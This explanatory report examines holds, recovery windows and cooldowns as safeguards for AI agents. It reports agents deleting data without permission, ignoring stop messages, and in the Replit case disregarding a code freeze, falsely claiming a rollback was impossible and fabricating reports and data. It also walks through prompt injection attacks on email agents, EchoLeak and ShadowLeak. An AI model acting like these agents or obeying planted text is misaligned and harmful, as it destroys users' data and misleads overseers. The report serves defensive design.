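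Backups protect against more problems than a recovery window does. They can survive a fire or a broken disk, and they may still hold the data when someone discovers a deletion three weeks later. They can also help with slow corruption if old enough copies exist. PocketOS apparently recovered because of a backup that neither the company nor its agent could reach.

But a backup can disappear in the same deletion as the original. PocketOS's founder complained that Railway stored volume-level backups in the same volume as the data. The developer with the missing files had a similar problem with Git, which keeps earlier versions of code. The agent had deleted Git's stored copies along with the working files, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. The cloud host Raff Technologies warns in *Delete volume* that deleting a volume leaves its snapshots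 (copies saved at one moment) intact, but deleting the virtual machine they belong to may delete them too.

An agent may also delete a backup on purpose to tidy up. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's home directory because it mistook the directory for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Claude misidentified the folder in that case, but deleting backups to tidy up would be just as dangerous with a real backup that had no other copy.

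Even a backup that survives is usually out of date. If a company backs up its bookings at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the backup lacks 15 hours of bookings. A deleted volume that is still in its recovery window has those bookings. Restoring the volume can also be much quicker, because nobody has to find a copy and rebuild the system around it.

A recovery window usually depends on the same provider and account as the original data, and it closes on a fixed schedule. It therefore makes sense to keep backups as well, somewhere the agent's credentials don't work. IANS also advises companies to isolate their backups from their agents. Where that isn't possible, a delay on deleting backups, like the one Railway added, at least stops a single command from destroying everything at once.

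Anyone who lets an agent manage cloud storage should check whether the provider allows deleted data to be recovered, because the rules vary a lot. DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes*, which the company last verified on 24 November 2026, warns that deleting a volume is permanent. NetApp, which makes storage systems for businesses, keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, according to its guide *How to use the Volume Recovery Queue*. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, those 12 hours end at 6 a.m. on Saturday, probably before anyone has noticed the mistake.

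## Instructions the agent misunderstood

Nobody wanted the deletions at PocketOS or on the Mac, so anyone who saw them could tell that something had gone wrong. When an agent misunderstands an instruction, it competently carries out a plan that isn't what the person meant. This can happen in three ways:

- The request is ambiguous. A user says "move Thursday's 3 p.m. meeting forward an hour", meaning 4 p.m., and the agent moves it to 2 p.m.
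- The agent forgets a constraint. A user tells it to show her every email before sending it, and three hours into the task it sends one without asking.
- The agent stretches the goal beyond its scope, as PocketOS's agent did when it ran into a credential problem and deleted a database.

The misplaced meeting shows why a misreading can be hard to catch. During a hold, a proposal to move a meeting to 2 p.m. looks normal. Afterwards, the agent reports in the user's own words that it moved the meeting forward an hour, so the report doesn't reveal the misreading. The calendar looks fine and there is no error message. Someone who knows that the user meant 4 p.m. has to look at the new time to catch the mistake.

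### Slips and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason drew a similar distinction for human error between a *slip*, in which a person carries out the right plan wrongly, and a *mistake*, in which the plan itself is wrong. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) illustrates this with coffee. Pouring milk into the coffee machine instead of water is a slip, while boiling the water before putting it in the machine is a mistake. Reason's third category, the *lapse*, is forgetting to do something. In his terms, a misplaced quotation mark in a delete command is a slip, even though people would call it a mistake in everyday English.

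People can notice a slip while making it, because their action doesn't match what they intended. A mistake matches the intention, so the person can detect it only from the outcome, according to Blavier and colleagues.

*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews experiments that measured how often people catch each kind of error. In 1984, Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while solving two statistics problems. They detected 87% of their execution errors, which are similar to slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which are similar to mistakes.

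A 1987 experiment by Rizzo and colleagues gave a less consistent result. Sixteen people used a computer database in two versions of a task. In one version, they missed 5% of their slips and lapses but 32% of the mistakes they made while solving unfamiliar problems. In the other, they missed 16% and 18%, respectively. In both versions, people usually recognised slips directly, but when they caught a mistake on an unfamiliar problem, it was usually because a result looked odd.

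According to Blavier and colleagues, David Woods found in a 1984 study that nuclear power plant operators easily detected their own execution errors, but it took an outsider to identify a wrong diagnosis. *Behind Human Error*, which Woods co-wrote, describes a later synthesis of studies of simulated and real plant emergencies. When someone had misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members with a fresh point of view.

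Alexander found a similar pattern in aviation incident reports. Pilots rarely reported slips, apparently because they fixed them before anything reportable happened. Air traffic control had to step in for most lapses and mistakes, and the mistakes often began with a misunderstanding between pilot and controller.

The percentages from these experiments describe small groups of people checking their own work, so they don't apply to people who supervise agents, though the reasoning applies better. An agent that compares its actions with its plan won't find a misreading, because the misreading is in the plan. Its supervisor is an outsider, like a newcomer to a control room. She has the advantage of knowing what she asked for, but she may see only the agent's summary, while the newcomer can look at the plant's instruments. A second AI model may not help as a checker, because it may interpret a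 vague request in the same way.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant running on a computer in her home, to go through her email inbox. She told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account.

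At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent it three messages telling it to stop, the last one in capitals, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

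The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a task approaches that limit, the surrounding software typically has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Yue says her instruction was lost in this step.

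A ten-minute hold on deletions would probably have saved the emails, because Yue was watching and knew at once something was wrong. But she would have needed a cancel button that worked directly on the email system, because her stop messages went to the agent, which could ignore them as it had ignored the original instruction. The emails may also have been recoverable, since one of the agent's commands referred to moving emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

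*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the case by giving a similar instruction to an agent running gpt-oss-120b in 100 sessions. Before compaction, the agent never deleted an email without permission. Afterwards, it did so in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the compaction summary. In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails without permission in only two.

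When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. The reminder helped a lot, but it didn't guarantee that the agent would follow the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also tested how the length of a conversation affects how many constraints survive summarising. In one set of agent tasks, the best combination of model and summarising prompt kept about 90% of constraints when it summarised 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 36% at 100,000. This fits Yue's experience. A trial on a small inbox can go perfectly for weeks because the conversation never gets long enough for the instruction to be lost.

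### Which instructions disappear

Compaction is more likely to keep some instructions than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 constraints. They used language models to find the constraints and check whether the next summary kept each one.

| Kind of instruction | Share that the next summary dropped |
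|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. The finished program can have every feature the user asked for even though the agent broke a rule while building it. Testing those features won't reveal the broken rule, and a longer recovery window won't help unless someone checks what else the agent changed.

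The losses also build up, because each summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The researchers think newer models may write better summaries, though they couldn't rule out other explanations.

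In those programming tasks, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context, so forgetting doesn't explain every broken rule.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The user was Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had spent nine days building an app with the agent. According to Dhaka Stream, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

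Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing code. According to SFist (2025), it also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded those instructions. As with PocketOS's agent, this account is weak evidence of what went wrong. The agent may have lost the instructions or treated the database as outside the code freeze, or it may not have misunderstood anything.

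Whatever the cause, the freeze was only an instruction, not an enforced delay. If Replit's software had rejected all changes until Lemkin lifted the freeze, it wouldn't have mattered how the agent interpreted the word.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He got his data back anyway, but another user might have given up. The Stack notes that he seemed to believe the agent, although Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin also said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data, so it could have misled him about more than the rollback. The service itself should give users instructions for undoing an action, ideally in the same message that tells them about it.

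### A worked example: "clean up old customer records"

In an invented example, a sales manager asks an agent to "clean up old customer records" in her company's database of 52,000. She wants it to merge about 900 duplicates left over from an old computer system. The agent instead decides to delete the records of every customer who hasn't ordered anything for two years. That would remove 18,400 records, including those of 312 customers who still pay for a service contract.

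In the first version of the safeguard, the company puts a 24-hour hold on the deletion and shows the manager the command:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2024-12-05';`

The manager may not know how to read the command. A database engineer would, but might see nothing wrong with it without knowing what the manager meant, because the request was about old customers and the command deletes old customers. Extending the hold to a week would help only if it gave them time to talk to each other.

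In the second version, the hold lasts just as long but shows the effects:

- Your request: "clean up old customer records"
- Proposed action: delete 18,400 of 52,000 customer records (35%)
- Customers with an active service contract: 312

The manager expected the agent to merge 900 duplicates, so she can see immediately that something is wrong if she reads the notice instead of clicking through it out of habit. The notice has to go to her or to someone else who knows what she wanted. Its numbers should come from a test run against the database, since the agent's own count could be wrong.

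The system could also show her some of the records, preferably starting with customers who have service contracts, followed by those who have spent the most. If it picked ten of the 18,400 at random, there would be only about a 16% chance of including a customer with a service contract. Names also help when the total looks right. If the agent had proposed deleting 950 records, the manager might have assumed they were her duplicates unless she saw who was on the list.

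In the third version, the agent deletes the records immediately, but the company can restore them for 30 days. The agent reports that it has cleaned up 18,400 old customer records. The manager can still reverse the deletion if she notices the number, but the task looks finished if she reads only "cleaned up old customer records".

If the service contracts renew annually, spread evenly over the year, about 26 of the 312 will come up for renewal during those 30 days. Some of those customers may complain when their renewal notice doesn't arrive, and an employee who looks into it could trace the problem to the deletion. But a former customer who would have received an offer next spring has no reason to complain now. The recovery window would probably catch this misreading only because the deletion was so large. For a misunderstood instruction, the right information often helps more than a long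 delay.

A hold can also guard against forgotten constraints if it shows the user's standing instructions beside the proposed action. Wang and colleagues built a tool that uses a small language model to read only the user's messages, keep a separate list of constraints and attach that list to each summary. The list preserved more than 90% of constraints in all three types of conversation they tested. They designed it to remind the agent, but a hold could also show it to the user. If Yue had seen "don't action until I tell you to" beside a request to delete emails, the contradiction would have been obvious.

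### Asking before acting

The agent could also have asked the manager what she meant by "old" before it did anything. Researchers have trained agents to ask such questions more often. In a test with deliberately vague instructions, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of the time. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly judged whether it needed to ask about 84% of the time.

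Users have to answer every question an agent asks, so more questions aren't always better. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a way for coding agents to pick the ones that matter. The method generates programs based on different possible answers to a question and checks whether they behave differently. If they don't, the agent doesn't need to ask. In the customer example, "Do you mean duplicates or inactive customers?" is worth asking because the answer changes which records the agent affects. The agent can skip "Should I start with the oldest?" if the same records disappear either way. The method chose questions more accurately than the alternatives for all four coding agents in the experiment.

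An agent can also restate its plan and let the user correct it. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests this kind of exchange by having coding agents question a simulated client, who confirms or corrects their interpretations before they start building software. The restatement needs to be specific. "I will permanently delete 18,400 customers who haven't ordered since December 2024" gives the manager the same information as the better hold, while "I will clean up the old customer records" leaves out the permanent deletion, the number of customers and the cutoff date.

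These studies give good reason to expect that questions would expose some misreadings earlier, but an agent that asks good questions in a test may still cause harm in a real office. An agent that is confident in the wrong interpretation may see nothing to ask about, so a hold that shows the action's effects is still useful as a second check. The hold also helps when the agent asks but then loses the answer, because compaction often drops constraints like a manager's reply of "only the duplicates, and don't delete anyone".

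## Actions triggered by malicious content the agent read

Unlike the failures covered so far, a prompt injection is meant to do harm. An attacker plants text that the agent reads and obeys. The resulting action can look like a simple mistake or a misunderstood instruction, but the attacker has a reason to make it hard to notice.

### From planted text to action

Suppose a small company uses an agent to sort its email. An attack could unfold in four steps:

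1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking enquiry that also contains a line telling AI assistants to forward the company's customer list to an outside address.
2. The bookkeeper asks the agent to summarise the morning's messages, and the agent reads the attacker's email along with the rest.
3. The agent takes the line for an instruction and adds a step to its plan.
4. The agent writes a tool call to send the list, and the email software sends it.

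The attacker doesn't need a password, because the agent already has access to the list. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), which proposes separating an agent's reasoning from its power to act, explains that language models can't reliably tell instructions from data, a limitation OpenAI has acknowledged. A standing rule such as "never send customer data outside the company" doesn't solve the problem, because the model processes the rule and the attacker's line in the same way and can follow the attacker's line instead.

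Fokou also cites the developer Simon Willison, who lists three things that together make such a leak possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The bookkeeper's agent has all three, and Fokou thinks most working agents do.

### Where a delay could sit

The company could delay incoming email before the agent reads it. A reviewer would then see the planted text itself, unless the attacker had made it invisible to human readers. But a bookkeeper who has to read every email first doesn't need an agent to summarise them, so a software scanner is better suited to this check than a person.

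A hold could instead come after the tool call and before the email is sent. The reviewer would see a request to send a file to an address, but probably not the line that caused it. How much she can learn from the request depends on whether the agent or the email software writes the notice. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own account of an action from the action's real effect. An agent that has followed an injected instruction might describe the email as "sharing the customer summary". If the email software writes the notice, it can show the recipient's full address and the name and size of the attachment.

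A recovery window after the action is too late to get the customer list back. It could help restore files that the attacker had made the agent delete, but the agent might not report the deletion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed this in its final answer. The competition's 41 scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

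### How visible the action is

Some injected actions are easy to spot. If the bookkeeper asked for a summary and the agent proposes paying a stranger $9,000, she can tell from the notice alone that something is wrong. A hold works well here for the same reason it would have worked for a deletion nobody asked for.

Other triggered actions closely resemble the task. Suppose the bookkeeper expects to pay a regular supplier $4,000, and a fraudulent email gives new bank details. The agent proposes a payment with the right amount, name and date but the wrong account number. Few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart, so giving her two days instead of two hours to look at the notice helps only if she compares the number with her records. Adding "first payment to this account" to the notice would help much more.

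An experiment without an attacker shows that plausibility affects which actions people approve. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, and they blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. But 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Eleven or 12 people allowed each of the other five actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

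An attacker would want the harmful action to look like the phone call. The participants also had an easier task than most supervisors, because the session took about 11 minutes and every notice described the action accurately in plain language.

The least visible actions are those that look like reading, such as opening a web page whose address carries data out of the company. A company that delays emails, payments and deletions but lets its agent browse freely will miss these leaks. Waghmare and Sufi found the same weakness in a rule that let agents read freely. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit oversight rule for financial transfers, deletions, credentials, permission changes and external messages. The list is sensible, but it doesn't mention opening a web page.

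### EchoLeak

The best-known leak of this kind is EchoLeak, a flaw Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the attack worked in a controlled research demonstration. The attacker sent an email, and Copilot later retrieved it while working with the company's data. Copilot followed the text planted in the email, collected information from outside it, and encoded that information in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft has fixed the flaw and reported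 no known attacks on customers.

Unlike EchoLeak, an earlier Copilot flaw leaked data only if the user clicked a link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into the link, in characters the user couldn't see. The required click worked something like a hold with a drop rule, though not a very good one, because the link looked harmless. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

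A hold on Copilot's emails wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the data didn't leave in one of those emails. A hold on every outgoing request would have covered it, but a reviewer would have had to approve a stream of web addresses, some containing encoded data she couldn't read. Microsoft had to close the route the data took.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the service's computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. The employer couldn't have put a hold on the request there either. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August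 2025, and there is no evidence of public victims.

### Whether supervisors notice

No published study seems to have measured how often people notice prompt injections while supervising a web or computer-use agent, which operates websites and programs through the screen. Several studies have measured something similar, with mostly discouraging results.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, had 303 people chat with an agent to complete three tasks each from a set of nine, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Five of the nine tasks used prompt injection, and the rest tampered with the agent's memory or tools. Participants didn't know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

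Among people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong, and only 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. The share who noticed something was 20% with a small warning beside every answer, and 25% with an alert that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and interrupted the work until the person dismissed it. That alert resembles a short hold at exactly the right moment, which a real system can't guarantee, and three quarters of people still noticed nothing.

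The alert helped far more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Noticed with a general warning | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel booking | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. Participants could see a badly written cover letter on the screen. In the email task, a malicious message made the agent reply with private information and then delete the evidence, so participants had to investigate to find anything wrong. This suggests that a system that holds emails needs to do the checking for the reviewer, for example by marking the private details in the draft.

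Participants rated a medical report as the most dangerous task, at 4.33 out of 5 for severity, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. With the general warning, people with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than the others, at 6.8% against 9.6%. The comparison between warnings is less certain because the paper gives group sizes of about 100 each in one place and of 183, 60 and 60 in another, but participants missed most attacks whichever sizes are correct.

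*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people supervise agents on websites that contain *dark patterns* rather than injections. Dark patterns are designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box that is already ticked. In the study, 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, or skip it to reject what the agent was doing. Participants avoided more of the manipulation when supervising than when working alone for 10 of the 16 patterns, did equally well for four and did worse for two. With pre-selected defaults, avoidance was 33% when they worked alone and 80% when they supervised.

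Yet the supervisors were less aware of the manipulation. When asked whether they had noticed it, they answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues explain that supervisors often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. A delay can therefore help a person stop an attack without recognising it, but only when the agent's behaviour looks odd. These participants also lost nothing by stopping, whereas someone who needs a flight booked by noon may be slower to do so.

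Eight participants also described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. A hold would have fixed that, but participants still wouldn't have known why the agent chose one product over another, which 13 participants had to guess.

People also miss planted text when they do the work themselves. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 39 people did tasks on altered copies of real websites, and 97.4% of them agreed to a privacy policy containing malicious instructions. The same attack succeeded 66% to 74% of the time against agents using models such as GPT-4o. The people presumably agreed without reading the policy, while the agents read it and followed the instructions. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns planted in web tasks, almost the same as the best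 agent's 68.3%. A reviewer adds less protection if she tends to miss what the agent misses.

It may be easier to prevent a bad action than to get a person to stop one. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but people weren't correspondingly better at intervening once a problematic action was visible. A clearer display may not help either. When 12 employees of a technology company checked a computer-use agent's answers in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface made them faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

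### Why accident statistics don't predict attacks

A company can't use its hold's record on agent accidents to predict how well it would catch attacks, because an attacker can aim for whatever the hold misses. A hold that caught nine out of ten accidents over a year might catch a smaller share of attacks.

Here are some invented figures for a company that holds emails, payments and deletions:

| How the harmful action looks | Share of accidents | Chance that the hold catches it |
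|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 90% | 95% |
| Resembles the task | 8% | 50% |
| Looks like reading | 2% | 0% |

The hold catches about 90% of accidents overall because nearly all of them are conspicuous. An attacker who wants data can use the route in the last row every time, and the hold then catches none of the attacks. If the company blocks that route, the attacker's next best choice is an action that resembles the task, and the hold catches half of those. Blocking the route would raise the share of accidents caught by at most two percentage points, so the accident figures would greatly understate how much it helped against attackers.

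An attacker can also time an attack for when the bookkeeper is on holiday, whereas an accident is no more likely then than at any other time. With a go-ahead rule, the attacker only needs her to be away until the hold ends. A drop rule removes that advantage. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents, applies one to ambiguous tool calls.

Attackers can also try again. If a hold catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of ten will get through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a reviewer who recognises the first one can block the sender and check what else the agent has read. Catching one attack is therefore more useful than catching one accident, but only if the reviewer realises it was an attack. If she cancels a strange payment and assumes the agent was just unreliable, the malicious email stays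 in the inbox, where the agent can read it again.

If every doubtful action goes to a person for review, an attacker can also deliberately flood that person with requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer as someone who tires, and finds that too many requests can make the system less safe. It concludes that a guard can withstand deliberate flooding only if it limits how many requests it passes on. An agent that suddenly produces fifty doubtful requests should probably be suspended, with one notice explaining why.

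### What the extra time is good for

A hold may still help despite the poor results for human reviewers, because it also gives other checks time to run. Software can scan for planted instructions in the material the agent has read. The scan takes seconds, so it doesn't justify a hold of several hours, but a longer hold lets the scanner use information that arrives later. For example, an email provider might identify a sender as malicious the next morning, after other customers complain.

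Scanners do best when the planted text looks like an attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's detection programs on 8,400 business emails, in pairs that were identical except for one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed an authorisation the user had never given. The newer program scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was given only the email, but a scanner also needs the user's request to tell whether the user authorised the action.

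A second AI model can make that comparison. *Approve What, Exactly?* tests models as reviewers. It gives them the user's exact request and the proposed action, and tells them to approve only what the user asked for. It makes sense to withhold the attacker's email from the reviewer, since the planted text might influence both models, and to withhold the first agent's explanation, which may repeat the attacker's reasons.

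In another of Yan's groups, a model checked each action first and referred some to the 44 participants. It referred all seven unrequested actions, along with three of the 11 that the task required, but the participants approved 46% of the unrequested ones. The test included only seven such actions and no attacker trying to fool the model, but the result suggests that a warning should explain what looks wrong. For some actions, a flag from the model should be enough to block them.

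Fokou's design goes further and has a program that runs separately from the agent decide whether each tool call goes ahead. The agent can't change the program's rules, and the program tracks sensitive data as it moves between tools. Fokou tested it with 280 harmful tool calls, submitted directly as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The program blocked 98.9% of them and no legitimate ones. This is much better than any of the human results, but Fokou chose a fixed set of calls, and a real attacker would look for more like the three that got through.

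The strongest reason to hold an action for hours is that someone can confirm it through a channel the attacker doesn't control. Before paying the $4,000, the bookkeeper can phone the supplier on the number in her own records and ask whether its bank details have changed. She shouldn't use the number in the email, since the attacker may have supplied that too. The call can expose a fraud that looks legitimate on screen, and there is no time to make it in the half second between a tool call and a payment. Someone has to make the call, so the system should hold the payment until she records the answer.

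### Limiting the agent instead

A company can also restrict what an agent may do once it has read untrusted material. After opening an outside email, the agent might still be able to summarise it and draft a reply, but not send anything or visit an unfamiliar web address. An injected instruction could still change the agent's plan, but the restriction would block the last step. This removes one of Willison's three ingredients, the ability to send data out, and works even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

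In a stricter version, one model writes the plan from the user's request before anything reads the emails, so planted text can't add a step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) say in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that isolating planning from untrusted material in this way gives the strongest guarantees of the defences researchers have proposed.

This defense makes the agent less flexible. An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally looks at the screen before each action, and the screen may show an attacker's text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tries to avoid this by planning the whole task in advance, arguing that the steps needed to use a program are fairly predictable. That is plausible for filling in a standard form, but less so for a request like "deal with whatever came in overnight", where the agent can't know what to do until it has read the messages.

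Restrictions are most useful against the attacks that a hold is least likely to catch. A block on unfamiliar web addresses would stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's site, without a reviewer having to decipher the address. But a restriction can't easily stop the fraudulent invoice. The bookkeeper wants the agent to read the invoice and pay it, so even a plan written in advance will include a step to pay the account number on the invoice, and the attacker only has to change that number. The company could let the agent pay only accounts already in its records, and hold a payment to any new account until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier.

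## Waiting before an agent installs new software

Code in a hijacked software package can run as soon as the agent installs it, so the attacker doesn't need the agent to obey instructions, as they would if they had planted them in an email.

Coding agents rely on *packages*, ready-made code that strangers publish on public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Most packages need other packages, which the installing program fetches automatically. Vishal Agarwal, a software executive, told the security company ReversingLabs that the average application contains more than 1,100 open-source components and that 64% of them arrive this way. Nobody has to review a new version before its release on npm or PyPI, and it becomes available worldwide within seconds, as Nesbitt explains in *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

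A hold on installations would give a reviewer little evidence that a package is malicious. If an attacker uses a publisher's own account to release a new version of a popular package, the reviewer sees the right name and publisher when the agent asks to install it. Uninstalling the package afterwards doesn't help much either, since its code may already have copied the passwords on the machine.

A minimum age rule, which programmers usually call a *dependency cooldown*, relies on other people to check new versions before the agent installs them. The registry records when each version came out, and the *package manager*, the program that installs packages, ignores any version that is too new. If the rule is three days and an agent installs a package at noon on Friday, the package manager skips everything released since noon on Tuesday and installs the newest version released before then. If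 an attacker published a malicious version on Wednesday morning and the registry removed it that afternoon, the agent never receives it.

### How quickly hijacked releases come to light

The developer William Woodruff made the best-known case for cooldowns in November 2025. According to Nesbitt, he examined ten attacks on open-source software. In eight of them, the attacker had less than a week before the malicious code was found and dealt with, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them. Woodruff calculated that a 14-day wait would have avoided all but one of the ten.

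He called this a "very small sample set", as quoted in a reply by insanitybit, a developer who disagrees with him. He also picked the attacks by hand. Even if he had drawn ten attacks at random, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 49% and 94%. No such list can include a hijacked release that nobody has noticed yet.

Two well-known attacks in March 2026 fit his pattern. The first hit LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use language models from many companies. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to an earlier compromise of the security tool Trivy, which exposed the token LiteLLM used to publish releases. On 24 March, the attackers published two versions that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. Installing one of them was enough to trigger the theft, as Willison notes in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026).

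A coding agent's tools were among the first to fetch the compromised LiteLLM release. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a plugin running inside the coding tool Cursor installed it because another package needed LiteLLM, though nobody at FutureSearch had asked for that version.

A week later, an attacker hijacked axios, a JavaScript package on which 174,000 other npm packages depend. In *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, Solar Designer (2026) reposted the lead maintainer's description of what happened. The attacker had posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker control of the computer. The attacker then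 published two malicious versions of axios and, when users posted warnings, used the maintainer's account to delete them.

The malicious axios versions installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). The table below also includes telnyx, another package in PyPI's report, and Nx, which Schneider discusses in *Dependency cooldowns*.

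| Hijacked package | Release to first report or detection | Release to removal or quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | About 4 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| axios, March 2026 | About 6 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes |

*Security Update* (2026), from LiteLLM, says the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is probably right, because PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time into stages. Either way, a one-day wait would have avoided all four attacks.

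People and programs downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in the few hours they were available. Based on the usual download rate, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations take whatever version is newest.

### Why the same wait misses accidental flaws

Programmers also introduce security flaws by accident, and these take far longer to become public. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, studied about 1,500 published vulnerabilities in npm packages. The median vulnerability was published about 71 months, almost six years, after the first vulnerable release. Critical flaws took about as long as the rest.

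A seven-day wait would catch almost none of these flaws, because the median time to discovery was 71 months. If flaws came to light at a steady rate, about one in 450 would be found in the first week. The real figure could be somewhat different, but the sample probably makes discovery look faster than it is because it leaves out unpublished flaws. The package list dates from September 2023, so the study can't show whether newer bug-finding tools have shortened the lag.

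A week is long enough for a signal of malware to appear, but far too short for a signal of an accidental flaw. Malware that steals passwords has to read files it has no legitimate reason to read and send them somewhere. It also differs suspiciously from the previous version of the package. An accidental flaw looks like ordinary code and may do nothing unusual until somebody exploits it.

Waiting can catch accidental faults that break things immediately. If a new release crashes every program that uses it, users complain within hours, and anyone who waited can skip it. Deliberate attacks can stay hidden for longer. According to insanitybit, the xz backdoor, malicious code that an attacker slipped into a widely used compression tool, went undetected for about five weeks, until somebody noticed a system running slower than it should.

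A much longer wait wouldn't solve the problem of accidental flaws. A company that refused all software less than six years old would miss six years of fixes, and attackers would know about many of the flaws in its software.

### Who finds the attack if everyone waits

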